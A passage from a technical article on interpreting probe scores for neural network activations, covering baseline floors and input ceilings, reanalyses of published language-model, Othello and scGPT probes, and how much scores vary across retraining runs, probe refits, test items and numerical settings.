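If researchers know exactly how the data were generated, they can calculate both conditional averages by numerical integration. Otherwise they have to fit predictors to $O$ and to $I$, just as they fit a probe to activations. Garg used the same four types of predictor for $O$, $I$ and the activations: a linear regression with a penalty on large weights, a small neural network and two ensembles of decision trees. Garg trained them on one part of the data, chose the best on a second, and measured its score on a third. In two simulated settings where the exact values were known, the estimates came close to them. For simulated gene data, the estimated headroom was 0.89 and the exact headroom was 0.88.

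A fitted predictor rarely matches the best possible one, so the estimated floor and ceiling both tend to be too low, and each error inflates the normalised score. Suppose a probe scores 0.60, the true floor is 0.30 and the true ceiling is 0.90, which gives a $U_H$ of 0.50. Underestimating the ceiling as 0.80 shrinks the denominator and raises $U_H$ to 0.60. Underestimating the floor as 0.20 adds 0.10 to both the numerator and the denominator, which increases any fraction below 1, so $U_H$ rises to 0.57. With both errors, $U_H$ is 0.67.

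### Two ways for headroom to vanish

Often the target depends on $O$ and on some hidden quantity $Z$, and the rest of the input, $X$, gives evidence about $Z$. Garg shows that the headroom then measures how far this evidence moves the best prediction:

$$\Delta \operatorname{Var}(T) = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(\mathbb{E}[T \mid I] \mid O)\big]$$

Suppose $T$ is the weight of a loaded lorry, $O$ is its empty weight, and $Z$ is the weight of the cargo. If the cargo is never more than a few parcels, even its exact weight hardly improves the prediction. The floor is then already close to the ceiling. Garg calls this weak target sensitivity. If the cargo is heavy but the text says only that the lorry is "loaded", the target depends strongly on $Z$ and the input doesn't reveal it. The ceiling is then close to the floor, which Garg calls weak identification. Each case has its own upper limit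 on the headroom:

$$\Delta \leq \frac{\mathbb{E}[L(O)^2 \operatorname{Var}(Z \mid O)]}{\operatorname{Var}(T)}, \qquad \Delta \leq \frac{M^2 \, \mathrm{MI}(X; Z \mid O)}{2 \operatorname{Var}(T)}$$

$L(O)$ is the most $T$ can change per unit of $Z$, and $M$ is the widest range $T$ can cover as $Z$ varies. The first limit goes to zero when $T$ barely responds to $Z$, and the second goes to zero when $X$ carries no information about $Z$ beyond what $O$ gives.

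In simulated gene data, Garg weakened the evidence about $Z$ in some runs and the target's dependence on $Z$ in others. The estimated headroom was 0.87 when both were at full strength and vanished when either was weak. When headroom is close to zero, a probe score can't show whether a network has inferred $Z$.

### A distribution shift that lowered the ceiling

The main experiment used small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, with between 3,345 and 793,601 parameters. Garg trained them on meta-analysis, which combines several studies of one effect into a single estimate. Each example had 32 studies. Study $i$ reported an estimate $x_i$ and its sampling variance $\sigma_i^2$, which is larger for small studies. The true effect also varied from study to study with a variance $\tau^2$, the heterogeneity, which the network never received. The correct weight for a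 study is $1/(\sigma_i^2 + \tau^2)$, and the probe's target was the logarithm of the total weight:

$$\log S_1 = \log \sum_{i=1}^{32} \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2 + \tau^2}$$

The restricted input was the list of sampling variances. The full input added the reported effects, whose spread gives evidence about $\tau^2$. Garg also probed for $\tau^2$ itself. The floor for that probe is zero because $\tau^2$ is independent of the sampling variances.

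The network then received smaller and noisier studies than its training studies, and the median share of a study's total variance due to sampling rose from 0.31 to 0.71. The results below are for the largest network, averaged over five runs.

| Target | Data | Floor | Ceiling | Probe R² | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\log S_1$ | As in training | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| $\log S_1$ | Shifted | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.82 |
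| $\tau^2$ | As in training | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| $\tau^2$ | Shifted | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.85 |

The ceilings fell about as steeply as the raw scores, and the probe recovered at least as large a share of the headroom as before, so the lower raw scores alone don't show that the representation got much worse. For $\log S_1$, the floor rose by 0.08 and the ceiling dropped by 0.35, so weak identification caused most of the loss of headroom. Noisy studies provide little information about heterogeneity. If the average effect were known, doubling a study's total variance would cut its information about $\tau^2$ to a quarter.

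The rise from 0.78 to 0.82 is smaller than the standard deviations across the five runs (0.06 and 0.08), so it isn't evidence of improvement. Although the share was stable, prediction error rose 12- to 15-fold in all but the smallest networks. On the original data, it was within 3% of the error of an estimator given the true $\tau^2$. On the shifted data, it was 2.1 to 2.6 times the estimator's error. Garg did not calculate the lowest error attainable without $\tau^2$, so it is unclear how much of the increase a better network could have avoided.

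### scGPT and the effect of different floors

scGPT is a model trained on single-cell RNA sequencing, which counts how often each gene's transcripts appear in individual cells. The counts for a gene vary from cell to cell for a technical reason and a biological one. Shallow sequencing makes counts noisy, and cells really do differ in how strongly they express the gene. The biological part corresponds to $\tau^2$ in the meta-analysis and the technical part to the sampling variance. Garg probed scGPT's activations for the equivalent of $\log S_1$, with sequencing depth as the restricted input and depth plus counts as the full input.

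A real gene's true biological variation is unknown, so Garg estimated it from half of the cells and took the model's input from the other half. Without this split, the ceiling predictor could have recalculated its target from the counts.

| Dataset | Floor | Ceiling | Probe R² | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10k human | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| 20k donors | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
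| 40k lung | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| 40k breast | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.28 |

The raw score is much higher for the 10k dataset (0.81) than for the 20k dataset (0.57). Subtracting the floors reverses the order, with gains of 0.21 and 0.44. As shares of the headroom, these gains are nearly equal, at 57% and 52%. Most of the difference in raw scores therefore came from sequencing depth, which alone predicts the target well in the 10k dataset. In all four datasets, scGPT represented only part of the biological variation. The true shares may be somewhat higher, because Garg compressed scGPT's activations to 64 numbers before probing but used the full feature sets for the floors and ceilings.

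### Four language-model studies revisited

Garg also calculated floors for four published sets of probes on language models, using simple descriptions of the input, mostly n-grams (short sequences of characters or words). Calculating these floors requires only the original inputs, labels and data splits, not access to the models.

Gurnee and Tegmark had trained linear probes on Meta's Llama-2 language models to predict the coordinates of named places and the dates of people, works and news headlines. Garg computed the floor from counts of the two- to four-character sequences in each name or headline. The table gives the published scores for the models with 7 and 70 billion parameters.

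| Dataset | Floor | Probe R² (7B / 70B) | Share of headroom (7B / 70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −0.17 / 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 / 0.83 | 0.46 / 0.58 |
| Entertainment | 0.16 | 0.79 / 0.89 | 0.75 / 0.86 |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 0.21 / 0.54 |

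Spelling predicts the location of world places surprisingly well, but the probes predict it much better. This isn't true for New York City, where the floor's 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37 includes the larger model's score and lies above the smaller model's. Names in the city often contain a borough or a street number, so we can't tell from these scores whether the models represent a map of it. The smaller model scores 0.79 for both historical figures and entertainment, but that score corresponds to 46% of the headroom for historical figures and 75% for entertainment.

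The second study concerns Othello, a board game in which placing a disc can flip the opponent's discs to the other colour. Li and colleagues had trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on sequences of moves and probed it for the state of each square. Garg computed a floor from who had played on each square and how long ago, which gives the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. This floor had an accuracy of 0.80. In Garg's rerun, a linear probe for black, white or empty reached only 0.74, while a nonlinear one reached 0.89 and recovered 45% of the headroom. Nanda and colleagues had proposed labelling discs by whether they belong to the player about to move. With those labels, the floor was 0.81, and a linear probe reached 0.99 and recovered 92% of the headroom. This is strong evidence that the network tracks flips, in a form that depends on whose turn it is.

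Marks and Tegmark reported that a direction in Llama-2's activations separates true statements from false ones. A baseline using word and character n-grams was near chance on most of their datasets, but it reached 0.97 and 0.99 on two that compare numbers. Results from a probe trained and tested on either of those two therefore provide little evidence of anything beyond the wording. Transfer between datasets is a better test. When Garg trained the baseline on both number datasets and tested it on statements about Spanish-English translations, its accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.97 for the published probes.

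The floor can also fall far below chance when the training and test datasets differ. Training on "larger than" statements and testing on "smaller than" statements gave a floor of 0.00, because the wording that indicates a true statement in one dataset indicates a false one in the other. A normalised score is meaningless in that case, so Garg compares the raw scores. The published probes scored 0.07 on the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55 on the 70-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's probe made nearly the same errors as a classifier that relies on wording, which is evidence that it did not find a general truth direction from that dataset alone.

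For user attributes, the text baseline is almost as accurate as the probes. Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. A classifier given only the words of the conversation reached 0.92 to 0.98, and every probe's accuracy fell within the classifier's confidence interval. Two language models had written the conversations while playing users with the given attributes, so the text reveals those attributes by design. The classifier's accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90 when Garg trained it on one model's conversations and tested it on the other's, so it had relied partly on habits of the model that wrote the text. Llama-2-Chat may still represent its users' attributes, but testing this requires conversations that don't give them away.

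### Setting the ceiling to 1

Garg set the ceiling to 1 in all four reanalyses. This is exact only for Othello, where the moves determine the board. In the other reanalyses, the ceiling can't be estimated from the probe's training data, because a predictor that has never seen the name "Lagos" can't know where the city is.

A ceiling that is too high lowers any positive share of headroom recovered. If the true ceiling for world places were 0.95, the larger Llama-2 model's share would be 88% instead of 77%. But a stronger text classifier might raise the floors, which would lower the shares. These two errors have opposite effects and unknown sizes, so the shares for places, dates, truth and user attributes are approximate.

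Normalised scores also become unstable when the floor is close to 1. Chen and colleagues used a second set of probes to steer the model. The education probe in that set scored 0.93, four points below the floor of 0.97, but its normalised score was −1.17. Comparing the score directly with the floor is more informative here and doesn't depend on the ceiling.

### Usable information and the meaning of a text floor

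The floors for the language-model studies don't quite fit the definition by conditional variance. The character sequences in a place name usually identify the name, so in principle they determine the place's coordinates as well as the name does. An ideal predictor would therefore raise the floor to the ceiling, leaving no headroom. Garg acknowledges that these descriptions can hold the same information as the input, and describes the floor as what the chosen predictors can learn from them with the probe's own training data.

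This makes the floor a measure of usable information, the quantity behind Hewitt and colleagues' conditional probing. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, introduced this quantity and showed that R² is a special case of it. Suppose every predictor in the family outputs a bell curve with a variance of ½, centred on a linear function $\varphi(X)$ of the variable it reads. Its loss is then $(T - \varphi(X))^2$ plus a constant, so the best predictor is ordinary linear regression, and

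$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to T) = \operatorname{Var}(T) \cdot R_X^2$$

Usable information does not obey the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that a feature computed from an input creates no new information but can make existing information more usable. The proof that activations can't beat the input ceiling therefore requires an unrestricted predictor. If researchers estimate the ceiling with linear regression on the raw input, a linear probe on the activations can exceed it. Even when the probe doesn't exceed it, the estimate can be much too low. When Garg used only linear predictors in the meta-analysis, the estimated ceiling on the original data was 0.63 instead of the exact 0.82, and the network appeared to recover 95% of the headroom.

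The amount of training data matters too. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, measured the information that a learner can extract after a given number of labelled examples. With very few examples, learners that used BERT's large representations overfitted, and so did worse than a learner that ignored the representations and used only the overall frequency of each label. Processing can increase this kind of information, as it can usable information. As the number of examples grows, the measure approaches usable information for the chosen predictors, or true mutual information if those predictors can express the true relation. A text floor should therefore be reported with its predictors and number of training examples. Garg used the probe's own training split, so the floor and the probe have the same number of examples.

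### What conditional probing adds

Hewitt and colleagues also applied conditional probing to the twelve layers of RoBERTa, again with the word embeddings as the baseline. They found that part-of-speech information derived from context persists into deeper layers, and that only the information already available in the embeddings fades. Simply subtracting the baseline score had suggested that part-of-speech information as a whole fades in the later layers.

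With R² as the measure and $O$ as the baseline, conditional probing gives the gain $R_{O,H}^2 - R_O^2$, where $R_{O,H}^2$ is the score of a probe that receives both $O$ and the activations. Garg found that this gain for $\log S_1$ halved under the distribution shift, from 0.58 to 0.31, which again looks like a degraded representation. The headroom, estimated with the same linear predictors, had also halved, from 0.62 to 0.33. Garg therefore divides the gain by the headroom:

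$$U_{H \mid O} = \frac{R_{O,H}^2 - \rho_O^2}{\rho_I^2 - \rho_O^2}$$

This score was 0.95 on both sets of data.

The conditional version also corrects the unfair result in the school-report example. The network that kept only the second mark had a $U_H$ of −0.67. A probe that also receives the heading can use both marks and reach the ceiling of 0.8, so $U_{H \mid O}$ is 1. With ideal predictors, $U_{H \mid O}$ is never below $U_H$, and the gap between them measures what the network discarded from $O$. The conditional score is better for testing claims that a network computes something beyond $O$, while $U_H$ is better for judging what a monitor could read from the activations alone.

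In Othello the two versions agree. Adding the activations to the record of who played where lowered the linear probe's accuracy by 0.001 with black and white labels and raised it by 0.18 with labels relative to the player. So with black and white labels, the linear probe found nothing in the activations that improved on that record, and its poor result did not arise because the network had discarded the record.

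### Choosing the restricted input

Every normalised score depends on which part of the input the researcher chooses as $O$, and the formulas don't specify that choice. Garg recommends stating it before looking at any probe score. Where no single choice is obvious, Garg recommends reporting a series of baselines, each containing the one before. For Othello with black and white labels, the series had three steps.

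| Restricted input | Floor | Linear probe's share | Nonlinear probe's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square and move number | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| Also the last few moves | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| Also who played on the square and when | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.45 |

With black and white labels, the linear probe appears to recover a third of the headroom over the weakest baseline, but it scores below the strongest one. With labels relative to the player, its share of the headroom only drops from 96% to 92% over the same three steps. The choice of baseline therefore changes the conclusion only for black and white labels.

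A stable share across a series of baselines is reassuring only if the floor rises along the series. Garg ran four nested baselines on TabPFN, a model for tabular data, to test whether it represented the energy of certain electrons in a molecule. The share stayed near 70%, but the floor rose only from 0.378 to 0.391 because the added descriptions of shape, charge and heat capacity hardly improved the prediction. The series shows that those descriptions don't explain the probe's success, but it doesn't test any simple description that would predict the target much better.

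Richer baselines are not always better. A baseline whose input already included the computed flips in Othello would reach an accuracy of 1 and leave no headroom. The most useful baseline uses the richest description of the input that still excludes the computation in question, and deciding where that limit lies takes knowledge of the task. The limit is especially unclear for places and truth, because a classifier can combine n-grams in ways that begin to amount to knowledge of the language. Declaring the baseline in advance also offers less protection in a reanalysis, because the probe scores are already public.

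Shares from different studies are comparable only if the studies used equivalent restricted inputs. For example, the values 0.72 and 0.45 in the Othello table come from the same probe on the same network.

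## How much probe scores change when a model is retrained

Retraining a network with a new seed usually changes its probe score, but it doesn't change the floor or the input ceiling. A score of 0.60 from one network is therefore only one of the scores its training recipe could produce. If a network trained with another recipe scores 0.54, the gap is evidence of a difference between the recipes only if it is large compared with the variation in scores between seeds.

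### Splitting the variation by source

Even with the same training recipe, property and type of probe, four things can change a probe score: retraining the model, refitting the probe to the same network, drawing a new sample of test items, and extracting the activations with different numerical settings, such as arithmetic precision.

Suppose a researcher trains $R$ networks from one recipe, extracts each network's activations $K$ times with different settings, fits $P$ probes to each extraction, and scores every probe on the same $n$ test items. If the sources act independently, the variance of the average score $\bar{S}$ is

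$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{S}) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{num}}^2}{RK} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{refit}}^2}{RKP} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{item}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{run} \times \text{item}}^2}{Rn}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{run}}^2$ is the variance between training runs that would remain with an unlimited test set. $\sigma_{\text{num}}^2$ is the variance from the extraction settings, and $\sigma_{\text{refit}}^2$ is the variance from refitting the probe. $\sigma_{\text{item}}^2$ is the variance in difficulty between items, and $\sigma_{\text{run} \times \text{item}}^2$ measures how much runs differ in which items they fail on.

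Fitting more probes reduces only the refit term. With a single network, the training-run term stays at full size no matter how many probes the researcher fits.

A nested design, in which each extraction belongs to one network and each probe to one extraction, can separate most of these variances. The steps below use invented numbers for five networks, with two extractions per network and three probes per extraction, which gives 30 scores.

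1. Compute the variance of the three scores within each extraction and average it over the ten extractions. This estimates $\sigma_{\text{refit}}^2$. A result of 0.0009 is a standard deviation of 0.03.
2. Average the three scores for each extraction, then compute the variance between the two averages for each network. This estimates $\sigma_{\text{num}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{refit}}^2/3$. If it comes to 0.00031, subtracting 0.0003 leaves 0.00001 for the numerical settings, a standard deviation of about 0.003.
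3. Average all six scores for each network and compute the variance of the five results. If it comes to 0.000555, subtracting $\sigma_{\text{num}}^2/2$ and $\sigma_{\text{refit}}^2/6$ leaves 0.0004, a standard deviation of 0.02 between networks.

The last figure still includes $\sigma_{\text{run} \times \text{item}}^2/n$, because the networks were all tested on the same finite set of items. Separating that term requires the results for individual items. When a source contributes little, subtraction can also give a negative variance estimate, which researchers normally set to zero.

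### Three seeds on one network

Many papers report a probe score as a mean and standard deviation over "three seeds". Often these are seeds for the probe, so the standard deviation shows how much the score varies when the probe is refitted, not when the model is retrained.

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, tested whether language models represent who is to perform an action. In "Anna told Ben to leave" it is Ben, and in "Anna promised Ben to leave" it is Anna. For each of 48 items in three languages, they trained a linear probe on the other 47 and tested it on that item. They reported the best accuracy over all layers and several choices of input. They repeated this with three probe seeds on each fixed network. The largest standard deviation in accuracy across seeds was 0.064, about three items out of 48, for the base version of Google's Gemma-4 E4B. For the other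 models it was at most 0.052.

Refitting a linear probe can give the same result every time. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, and training reaches it from any starting point if run to convergence. Lu and colleagues used no penalty and stopped after 100 passes through the data. With only 47 training examples, many different sets of weights can fit the labels perfectly, and the seed probably determined which of them the probe approached.

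This variation affects one of their comparisons. They find that probes generally do at least as well as a readout that applies the model's own output layer to its intermediate activations. In their main results, which use a single probe seed, the probe and the readout both have an accuracy of 0.604 on the Gemma-4 base model. Averaged over three seeds, the probe scores 0.569, below the readout. Most of the other gaps are too large for refitting to explain. For example, on the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, the probe scores 0.938 and the readout 0.708.

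The small test set is a larger source of uncertainty. When Lu and colleagues resampled their items, keeping translations of the same item together, the 95% intervals for individual results were 0.23 to 0.42 wide, which corresponds to standard errors of about 0.06 to 0.11.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Seeds to Semantics*, describe a similar procedure more precisely. They probed diffusion models, which generate an image from random noise in many small steps. They repeated each probe three times, each time with a new training subset and new training randomness, but kept the image generator and the test set fixed. They present the spread in scores as a check across independently trained probes, and use the word "seed" only for the noise from which an image starts. Unlike the replicates of Lu and colleagues, theirs also show how much the score depends on the probe's training examples,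 but neither study retrained the network being probed.

### Repeated pre-training runs

In 2021, Sellam and colleagues released 25 copies of BERT-Base, which gave researchers an early way to measure variation between pre-training runs. Each copy took about four and a half days to train on 16 of Google's TPU chips. They compared the copies with the original BERT on standard language tasks. The original scored within the range of the copies on most tasks, but it beat all 25 at recognising duplicate questions and did worse than all of them at answering questions about a passage. Some of these differences may come from small changes in the training setup, but a researcher who had only the original could not have known that its scores on those two tasks were unusual.

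In *Hypnos*, Carter and Tarassenko (2026) report probe scores from three pre-training runs. Hypnos is a model of overnight sleep recordings, such as brain waves, heartbeat and breathing. The main experiments use one pre-training seed to save compute. To check stability, they trained a small version three times on a single brain-wave channel and fitted linear probes for sleep stage and for apnoea, a pause in breathing. Cohen's κ measures agreement with the expert labels, corrected for chance, and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

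| Probe target and measure | Patient group | Mean over three runs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep stage, κ | Also in training data | 0.7930 | 0.0004 |
| Sleep stage, κ | Held out entirely | 0.7646 | 0.0013 |
| Apnoea, AUC | Also in training data | 0.7825 | 0.0014 |
| Apnoea, AUC | Held out entirely | 0.7812 | 0.0095 |

These standard deviations are small, but within one study the largest is more than 20 times the smallest. For apnoea, the average score is almost the same in both patient groups, but the standard deviation is seven times larger in the held-out group. Measuring retraining variation on familiar data may therefore greatly underestimate it for a probe that will be used on new data. Three runs also give an imprecise estimate of the standard deviation. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about half the estimate to more than six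 times the estimate.

The variation on held-out apnoea could matter for comparisons between models. With all eight sensors, a probe on Hypnos reached an AUC of 0.795 for apnoea in the held-out group, against 0.777 for SleepFM, an older model. Carter and Tarassenko found the difference significant, but their test accounts only for variation between recordings, and each model's score comes from a single training run. If the AUC of both models had a standard deviation of 0.0095 between runs, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 0.013, and a gap of 0.018 would not be unusual. This check is rough because the 0.0095 comes from a smaller network with one sensor and a different probe.

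*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence for language models. It extended Pythia, a family of open language models, to ten training runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run's random seed changed both the initial weights and how the training text was divided into batches, so the runs can't show which matters more.

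Van der Wal and colleagues probed the runs throughout training for seven properties, including part of speech, grammatical relations, names, sentiment and topic. The probe's input was a learned weighted average of all layers. At every model size, the scores began to rise after about 1,000 training steps and had mostly levelled off by 10,000. They conclude that representations are largely stable across seeds. However, they plot the standard deviations as shaded bands without listing them, and the correlations they report, such as 0.99 for probe performance, compare learning curves between model sizes. Two curves that both rise from near chance to a plateau correlate strongly even if their final scores differ by several points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that runs learn these properties on a similar schedule, but it gives no figure to compare with a gap of 0.06.

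Runs with similar average scores can also answer individual items differently. On multiple-choice questions, agreement between a run and the first run of the same size settled at a κ of about 0.5. With four equally popular options, this means two runs choose the same answer about 62% of the time.

Two of the 50 runs were outliers, both at 410 million parameters. Their training loss, the error that training is meant to reduce, had sudden spikes, and on some tasks their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the mean for their size. A random sample of three of the ten runs at this size would include at least one of these outliers 53% of the time. A two-standard-deviation rule can miss outliers when there are so few runs, because the outliers themselves increase the standard deviation. If eight of ten runs had the same score and the other two shared a lower one, those two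 would each be only 1.9 standard deviations from the mean. Spikes in the training loss are a better reason for excluding a run, since researchers can check for them before fitting any probe.

When a model is retrained, a computation can appear in a different part of the network even if it develops at the same point in training. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, studied attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in nine training runs at each of four Pythia sizes. Heads that attend to the immediately preceding token appeared at almost the same point in every run, after about 1,000 steps, but their position in the network varied considerably more. The best layer for a probe may also differ between runs, so researchers should choose it separately for each run, by a rule that doesn't use the test items.

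### Differences that come from a finite test set

Suppose two runs of the same training recipe reach accuracies of 0.86 and 0.82 on the same 400 statements. The better run may have learned more, or it may have scored higher on these statements by chance. Jordan (2023) separated these explanations in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* by training image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, 60,000 times for each of several training durations.

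The networks that trained longest, for 64 passes through the data, had an average accuracy of 94.42%. The best and worst differed by 1.4 percentage points, and the best exceeded 95%. Jordan then split the 10,000 test images in half. If some runs were really better, those that did well on the first half should also have done well on the second. On the second half, the top quarter of runs from the first half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average, and the best run from the first half was no better than average.

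When a run's errors on different images are almost independent, its test score is like the average of 10,000 coin tosses, one per image, with each coin biased according to that image's error rate over repeated training. If the errors were fully independent, the standard deviation between runs would be 0.145 percentage points. The observed value was 0.149.

The variance of test scores between runs overestimates, on average, the variance in their true accuracy. Jordan shows that the excess over the prediction from independent errors can be rescaled into an unbiased estimate. The scaling follows from counting pairs of items, and gives

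$$\hat{\sigma}_{\text{run}}^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(V_S - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} V_i\right)$$

$V_S$ is the variance of test accuracy across runs, and $V_i$ is the variance across runs of the result on item $i$, scored 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. For the long trainings, the true standard deviation is about 0.03 percentage points, and the true variance is about one-twentieth of the variance observed on the test set.

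The same correction applies to the invented nested design, where a variance of 0.0004 remained between networks. If the scores are accuracies on 400 statements and the average $V_i$ is 0.08, test-sample noise contributes 0.08/400 = 0.0002, half of the apparent variance between networks. AUC and R² aren't simple averages over items, so researchers can split the test set in half instead. The covariance across runs between scores on the two halves estimates the true variance between runs.

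Jordan also found that test-set noise can be predicted for two-class tasks, because repeated runs tend to be calibrated as a group. For example, about 70% of the items that 70% of runs label "true" are true. If a share $q$ of the runs labels an item true, the variance of the result is $q(1-q)$ and the expected error rate is $2q(1-q)$. The average $V_i$ is therefore half the error rate, and the standard deviation from test noise is $\sqrt{\text{error rate}/2n}$. For an accuracy of 0.84 on 400 statements, this is 0.014.

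Some variation between runs is real rather than test noise. Networks trained for only four passes had a standard deviation of 0.56 points, while independent errors alone would give 0.22, so most of their variation was real. Real differences also appeared when training was unstable and when the test data came from a different source than the training data. Fine-tuning BERT produced little real variation with the base model but a significant amount with the larger one.

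The experiments measured the accuracy of whole classifiers, and probes on retrained networks may behave differently. The exceptions are still relevant because researchers often test probes on data unlike their training set. The larger spread for Hypnos on held-out patients fits the pattern for shifted data. Before describing one run as better than another, a researcher should check that its advantage on one half of the test items also appears on the other half.

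### Numerical settings at extraction

A frozen network can give slightly different activations for the same sentence. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions affects the sum. On graphics processors, that order depends partly on the batch size, the number of inputs processed at once. Number formats that store fewer digits make the differences larger.

In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) tested 768 probes for sentiment and spam on three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Khatri trained each probe on activations from one configuration and tested it on activations from others. The configurations differed in batch size (4, 8 or 16) and numerical format (32-bit, float16 or bfloat16).

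At the last token of the prompt, probe accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points across 1,392 comparisons, and 0.076% of predictions changed. When only the batch size varied and the model ran in 32-bit precision, none of 201,960 predictions changed. In bfloat16, which keeps the fewest digits, a new batch size typically moved the activations by about 1% of their length, but this changed the probes' predictions only for a few examples very close to the decision boundary.

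The changes were larger when Khatri probed text as the models generated it. Accuracy moved by up to 2.35 percentage points, and 2.8% of verdicts changed. When two tokens are almost equally likely, rounding can change which one a model chooses, which then affects the rest of the text. With bfloat16, changing the batch size caused 25% of the examples to diverge by the twentieth generated token. Where the two texts had diverged, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 0.12–0.15% where they still matched. The verdicts therefore changed mostly because the text was different.

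Accuracy alone doesn't show much of this, because verdicts that change from right to wrong cancel out those that change from wrong to right. Khatri found that the number of changed verdicts was two to nine times what the change in accuracy suggested. However, the changes were not consistently in one direction, and AUC moved by at most 0.05 percentage points.

Researchers can make this source almost negligible by extracting all activations from the same fixed text with the same number format and batch size. Overflow is a more serious problem. In float16, Gemma-3-4B produced activations beyond the format's range, and Khatri had to discard every result from that combination. Repeating the probe training with the same seed reproduced every score exactly, but Khatri did not measure the effect of changing the probe seed.

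### When the pipeline outweighs the model

How much each of these sources affects the score depends on the method, and the object of study can be one of the smallest sources. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) examined automated interpretability scores, which researchers use to compare sparse autoencoders. One language model describes what activates a feature of the autoencoder, and another scores how well the description predicts the feature's activity on new text.

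The experimenters varied four parts of this pipeline: the text collection, the random draw of example passages, the model that writes the description, and the wording of the description. They also compared three autoencoder designs on each of two language models. They then divided the variance among these sources using a random-effects model, which generalizes the calculation in the nested design.

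The pipeline choices together accounted for more variance than the autoencoder design for all four scores tested and on both language models. For the simulation score, which is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance on Pythia-160M, while the design accounted for less than 7%. The design's largest share in any condition was 11%, and in that condition the choice of text collection accounted for 50%.

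Some of this variation may be real, since a feature that responds to computer code should score differently on code than on encyclopedia articles. But scores were also unstable between two collections of general web text. A new random draw from one collection should not change which features are interpretable, yet under new draws, the ten features with the highest simulation scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as random selections would. Estimates based on three designs are imprecise, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the consistent order.

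Probe scores don't depend on a language model's written descriptions and may be more stable than scores that do. The result is still a reason to measure how much scores vary within the pipeline before attributing a gap to the models. Average scores in this study changed much less than the scores of individual features, so a small difference between averages doesn't show that the pipeline is stable. Reliability is the share of variance that persists across repetitions.

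### How many runs a comparison needs

With one score per training run, the 95% interval for a recipe's mean score is

$$\bar{S} \pm t_{R-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{R}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation between runs and $t_{R-1}$ is a multiplier from Student's t distribution. For a large number of runs the multiplier is 1.96. For few runs it is larger, because $s$ itself is uncertain: 4.30 for three runs and 2.26 for ten. The table gives the half-width of the interval in multiples of $s$. The last column applies to the difference between two recipes with equal numbers of runs, if both have the same true variance and the researcher pools the two estimates of it.

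| Runs per recipe | One recipe's mean | Difference between two recipes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.0 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 25 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

For a single recipe, increasing the number of runs from three to five halves the width of the interval, and increasing it from five to ten reduces the width by about a further 40%. A single run gives no interval because it provides no estimate of $s$.

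Suppose model A averages 0.60 over several training runs and model B averages 0.54, a gap of 0.06. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.02, three runs per recipe give a 95% confidence interval for the gap with a half-width of about 0.045, which excludes zero. If the standard deviation is 0.05, the half-width is 0.11 with three runs per recipe and 0.07 with five, both too wide to exclude zero. Ten runs reduce it to 0.047, which is narrow enough. But the observed gap also varies from study to study, so a study needs about twelve runs per recipe to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 0.06 when the standard deviation is 0.05.

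These intervals treat the test items as fixed. Sellam and colleagues' Multi-Bootstrap also includes the uncertainty from the items. It draws runs and test items at random with replacement, recomputes the average score, and repeats this many times. The spread of these averages reflects the uncertainty from both runs and items. When a study compares two treatments of the same networks, each draw uses the same runs for both, so differences between runs largely cancel. When the study compares networks trained separately under two recipes, each recipe needs its own draw of runs.

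The bootstrap can't make up for a lack of runs. With three runs, there are only ten different combinations to draw, and the bootstrap underestimates the standard error due to the runs by about 18%. It also doesn't include the t interval's wider multiplier.

Occasional failed runs, such as those in PolyPythias, violate the t interval's assumption that scores are roughly normally distributed. Researchers should decide before probing whether their claim covers all runs of a recipe or only those with stable training, and report how many they excluded. The public Pythia and BERT runs allow such studies without new pre-training, but only for small models. van der Wal and colleagues mention a then-unreleased set of ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter model. For most larger models only one run is available, so a probe comparison between them supports claims about those particular networks, not about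 their training recipes.

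## Computing a reliability ceiling from repeated training runs

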